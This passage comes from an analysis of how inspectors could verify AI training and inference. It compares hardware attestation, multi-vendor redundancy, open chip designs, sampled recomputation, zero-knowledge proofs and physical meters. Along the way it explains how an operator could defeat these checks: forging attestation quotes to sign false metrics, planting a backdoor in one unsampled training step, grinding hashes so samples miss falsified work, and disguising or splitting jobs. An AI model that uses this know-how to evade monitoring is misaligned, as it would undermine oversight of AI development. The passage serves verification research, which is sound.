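Fields nevertheless expects the three-tier framework to "degrade gracefully", so that if the platform quote fails, the continuous metrics and the zero-knowledge proofs still work as independent checks. But in the framework's own design, the key that signs the metrics depends on that quote, so the metrics are not an independent check.

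If a developer can forge a platform quote, it can put the hash of its own public key into the quote and keep the private key on an ordinary computer. It can then sign any gradient ratios it likes, all below the limit of 10, and the auditor's checks of the signatures, counters and hash chain will still succeed. An outside witness could confirm when each hash arrived, but not whether a GPU had computed the value behind it. The signed metrics therefore add no evidence beyond the quote itself.

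The claim is more plausible for other failures. If a flaw leaks data from the TEE but leaves the signing key and the program intact, the metrics are still genuine. They might also expose an outsider who corrupts the training data but has no control over the monitoring program. But they can't act as a second check on an operator that has already defeated the TEE.

The periodic audits also depend partly on the platform. A benchmark score signed inside the TEE is only as trustworthy as the quote behind its signing key. The same is true of the signature on the Merkle root over all three tiers, so a developer with a forged quote could replace the whole collection.

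Zero-knowledge proofs are the exception, because their validity depends on mathematics rather than on a chip. But they cover far less than the metrics do. By Fields's figures, they can verify single outputs from models with up to 13 billion parameters, but the largest model whose full training has been verified has about 10 million parameters, and proving each training step takes 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. A proof for a single output shows that it came from particular weights, but not how the developer trained them or which model produced the outputs other users received.

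## Ways to depend less on a single vendor

How far an auditor can rely on a chip vendor depends on whom the auditor is checking and how much that party would spend to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

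### Who could accept the vendor's word

A cloud customer usually faces the least risk of cheating, because a provider that is caught could lose its business. A domestic regulator should expect some covert cheating, but it can also demand documents, question engineers and impose fines. If the chip vendor is headquartered in the same country, the regulator has legal power over the vendor too. The regulator can then treat signed metrics as one piece of evidence among several.

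A state checking a rival has none of these powers. O'Gara and colleagues think hardware mechanisms might be most valuable in this situation, where neither side can rely on legal remedies. But they warn that today's TEEs were designed for other threats, and that the stakes would attract much stronger attackers. Attestation may therefore provide the least assurance in this situation, even though demand for it may be greatest.

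The vendor's nationality affects the two sides differently. Nvidia has no obvious reason to help a Chinese data centre full of its GPUs forge quotes for American inspectors. But when Chinese inspectors check an American data centre, the vendor is subject to the laws of the government under inspection. The Chinese operator might also suspect that its own chips contain a backdoor. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a deliberate backdoor to voice messages, as a warning about public acceptance. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and to weaknesses in the technology, and the chip was never widely used. The episode also gives a foreign government a concrete reason to doubt American assurances.

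Experts disagree partly because some are judging today's technology and others its prospects. Ansari judges what exists now and rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state-level operator. Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem but considers the security flaws "numerous and fixable" and still recommends TEEs. Companies already sell private AI services that run in TEEs, so they have a commercial reason to fix many of the weaknesses that would concern an inspector. TEEs could also let an auditor check that safety filters ran without reading anyone's conversations.

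This optimism seems more justified for a domestic regulator than for a treaty. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service robust to extreme adversaries. Customers pay for protection against hackers and dishonest administrators, but hardly for protection against a hardware owner with a laboratory. Governments would probably have to fund protection against such owners themselves.

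They could also share control of the keys. Ansari notes that states acting together can set up shared certification authorities that no single jurisdiction could build alone. If both sides of a treaty registered each chip at installation and signed a certificate for its key, the vendor could no longer invent extra chips later, because inspectors would accept only keys on the joint list. But a vendor that had secretly kept copies of the keys could still forge quotes from chips on the list. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions as a way around this. These circuits derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations, so nobody has to generate the key and fuse it into the chip. The two sides would still have to trust the circuit's design.

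### Several vendors at once

*Attestable Audits* suggests running each step of an audit on several kinds of TEE independently, so that each party can later choose which attestation to trust. Suppose an audit uses three vendors' platforms, and attackers have broken each with an independent probability of 5%:

chance that attackers can forge all three attestations = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

chance that at least one platform leaks the data = 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

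Compared with a single platform, the risk of forgery falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000, but the risk of a leak almost triples. This trade-off is attractive for a public benchmark on a model with published weights, but much less so when the test questions or the weights are secret, because every extra platform is another place to steal them from.

The chance of a successful forgery is 0.0125% only if the auditor also requires all three results to agree, which lets a single broken platform block an honest developer's result. If the auditor accepts any two matching results, the chance rises to 0.725%.

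Two vendors in the same machine do not provide this kind of protection. A server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU needs both to be sound, so at the same 5% each, the chance that at least one is broken is 9.75%. Adding more processor vendors doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia. If three platforms have different processors but all use Nvidia GPUs, and a broken GPU is enough to falsify a result, the calculation becomes:

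0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ = 5.01%

Almost all the benefit of using extra vendors is then lost. The vendors' own failures are also not independent. The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited similar weaknesses in how Intel and AMD protect memory. TSMC manufactures chips for both AMD and Nvidia, and a government that can put pressure on one American vendor can presumably do the same to another. Even a 1% chance of a flaw that breaks all three platforms together raises the risk of forgery to about 1.01%, roughly 80 times what it would be if the platforms failed independently. If the platforms also run the same monitoring program, a bug in it would produce the same wrong number on all three.

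Running everything three times is practical for a benchmark that takes an hour but hardly for a training run that takes months. The auditor would also need tolerance bands to compare results from different chips. The approach is ready for small audits in principle, although *Attestable Audits* ran its prototype only on Amazon's platform and left Intel's and AMD's for future work.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest a use of diversity that needs less computing, in which a fleet mixes chips of different designs but runs each job only once. Somebody who breaks one design can falsify only the work done on those chips, but if a third of a large data centre uses that design, the developer can still hide a great deal.

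### Open chip designs

Open chip designs let outsiders check what a chip's circuits do, which they normally have to trust the vendor to tell them. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. OpenTitan, a design for a small security chip, and Caliptra, a block that manufacturers can build into larger processors, both serve as roots of trust.

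An auditor can inspect the code that describes the circuit, the firmware that runs first, and the tests. The auditor can also simulate the design or try to prove mathematically that no command reveals the private key. O'Gara and colleagues think it is unrealistic to produce such proofs for every component under every condition, but worthwhile for the most critical ones. A root of trust is a good candidate because it is small. It should add very little overhead, since it works mainly at start-up and when the chip signs something.

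However, an open root of trust is only part of the hardware that the verifier must trust. The circuits that encrypt memory and isolate virtual machines can remain proprietary, as can the rest of the GPU, and a flaw in these parts could still let an operator falsify a metric.

The auditor also has to know that the factory made the published design. A finished chip has billions of transistors in many layers, and nothing on the outside shows whether somebody added a malicious circuit, known as a hardware Trojan. Scanning electron microscopes can image the layers and are getting cheaper, but reaching the lower layers normally destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only samples. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for an attacker to find and target a security feature and for a defender to find a Trojan. Inspectors could watch the factory make the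 chips, but Gloria Z points out that everybody else would then have to trust the inspectors.

Publishing a chip's circuit design doesn't reveal who has a copy of the secret key that the factory puts in the chip. An open design would therefore work best with joint registration or with keys that the chip derives itself.

Open roots of trust already exist, but a fully open AI accelerator with a TEE is much further off. O'Gara and colleagues warn that significant changes to accelerators could take several years to reach production. They assume accelerators last about three years, so older chips would take roughly another three years to leave service. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open silicon before seeing how many companies support such projects, and now regards it as the way forward.

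### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors can avoid relying on the operator's chips by repeating some of the work on machines they trust. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. The operator publishes a hash of each job's weights, inputs and outputs as soon as the job finishes.
2. The inspectors choose jobs at random.
3. The operator hands over the data for these jobs, and the inspectors check them against the hashes.
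4. A trusted machine repeats the jobs, and the inspectors compare the results within a tolerance band.

The order matters because an operator that knew the sample in advance could do only those jobs honestly. If a share f of the jobs is false and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false job is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

This assumes that every check recognises a false job. The table gives the number of checks needed.

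| Share of false jobs | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

Checking a large data centre can take a small share of its computation, because the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of jobs. If a site with 10,000 GPUs declares a million similar jobs a month, repeating 299 of them takes about 0.03% of its computation, equivalent to three GPUs. Sampling is much worse at finding a rare but important change. If a developer plants a backdoor in one step of a 10,000-step training run, checking 300 steps has only a 3% chance of including that one.

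The trusted machines need access to the model, which developers may resist. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the answers of commercial AI services, points out that rerunning a job requires the weights, the full context and the random seed. A customer of a closed model has none of these. Inspectors could get them under an agreement, but the developer would want to be sure that the weights stay on the trusted machines.

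Gloria Z suggests repeating the work in mirrored confidential virtual machines for this reason. This again requires trust in the chip vendor, but less of it. Inspectors need only a few machines, and they can choose the vendor and keep the machines under joint guard. If the TEE on these machines fails, the developer's weights could leak, but the developer can't forge a result unless it also gains access to the guarded machines.

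In one version that Gloria Z describes, all of a data centre's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets at random. The operator must show that each chosen packet belongs to an earlier commitment and then repeat the computation behind it. This makes it harder for the operator to leave a job off the list, as long as no traffic bypasses the gateway. So far, researchers have tried such protocols with a small model in a CPU enclave. Gloria Z thinks the protocols still need tests with frontier models and production systems.

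### Proofs in place of hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require a trusted machine. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then records the computation as a long list of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. The verifier checks combinations of these equations at random points, where a false computation would almost certainly fail. Proofs of AI inference have become much more practical since Fields put their limit at 13 billion parameters in February 2026.

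Methods for proving a model's computation improved quickly in 2026. In March, *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete transformer blocks only at small sizes and projected that a GPT-2-scale model would take about two minutes with 12 GPUs. By November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) had proved the computation for 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. One processor core could verify the proof in 19 seconds.

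Generating a proof still takes far longer than computing the answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, it took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as with a widely used 8-bit alternative. For Qwen3-32B, it took up to 68 times as long even compared with Solberg's software. By comparison, confidential mode on Blackwell usually has an overhead of a few percent to a few tens of percent.

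Sable also requires the provider to run a modified model. Solberg replaces the model with an integer version in which every rounding step is fixed, to avoid the rounding differences that also complicate recomputation. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

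However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so the system suits models with public weights. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, FlashProve proves a batch of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds. By default, though, each FlashProve proof checks only one generated token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

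Song objects that the expense and the modified model are obstacles for a commercial service. FlashProve-Next leaves the original model running and proves that a random sample of its computation was correct within rounding error. The detection formula is the same as for recomputation, but no inspector needs to be present. In the main version, the provider derives the sample from a hash of its own record, so a dishonest provider could keep changing irrelevant details in the record until the sample missed the false part. To allow for up to 2^64 such attempts, Song requires 315 samples to detect cheating that affects half of the work. If an inspector picked the samples instead, five would give a 97% chance of catching it.

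The default setting is too lenient for most monitoring because a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. A version that uses an outside random seed and 153 samples already took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a full proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

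Proofs of training are less advanced. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that a proof of LoRA fine-tuning takes 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one, excluding the substantial time needed for commitments. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) breaks training into challenges of 512 tokens.

| Source | Model | Work covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens of inference | 92.5 s |
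| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens of inference | 397.5 s |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 texts, one token checked in each | 223 s |
| Song | Qwen3-0.6B | Random sample of the computation | 450 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | OPT-13B | Fine-tuning | 249 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Largest model, 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens of training | 130.6 s |

At the last of these speeds, a single prover would take about 81,000 years to prove a training run on 10 trillion tokens. Proving a random sample is more realistic. To have a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of the run, an auditor needs 299 challenges, which would take about 11 hours. Committing to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model takes roughly half an hour, so the commitments would add about six days if every challenge concerned a different checkpoint. That is slow but possible for a model of this size, though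 frontier models are much larger.

Sampling also makes proofs of inference practical. If a proof takes 50 times as long as the answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds 5% to the computation. At that rate, the 299 proofs needed to detect a 1% share of false answers would be drawn from about 300,000 answers. The provider must not know beforehand which answers the auditor will choose. Output entropy is calculated from numbers that a proof of inference already covers, so developers could probably prove that metric too, with some extra computation.

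Anyone can check a proof years later without the vendor's certificates or revocation lists, which are needed to check a quote. But a proof shows only that the provider has a valid computation for the answer. Song stresses that it does not show which GPU did the work, and it can't rule out other, undeclared work.

### Seals, meters and cables

Physically securing the hardware reduces reliance on the vendor's defences against tampering, but not on how the vendor handles keys. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures with a mesh of sensors that erase the keys when somebody breaks in, as some commercial security modules already do. Another design derives the key from the physical properties of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes these properties, so the key is lost even if the power is off.

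Most existing enclosures protect small, low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so their enclosures have to release heat without leaving openings for tools. Enclosures also make repairs harder, and false alarms would be a nuisance. In a data centre with 10,000 enclosures, one false alarm per enclosure per century would still mean about two a week. Simple seals and cameras are available now, but sealed enclosures for AI servers need more research.

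Inspectors can own the power and network meters, so these don't depend on the chip vendor. The meters add no overhead to the computation and help spot large discrepancies. However, O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could disguise a job by adding irrelevant computation, or spread the job over several data centres.

Slow cables make the second trick harder, and this physical limit holds without trusting anyone's promise. Two sites that train a 70-billion-parameter model together and exchange all 140 gigabytes of gradients would need almost 19 minutes per exchange over a one-gigabit-per-second link. This barrier is likely to weaken, because researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication between sites.
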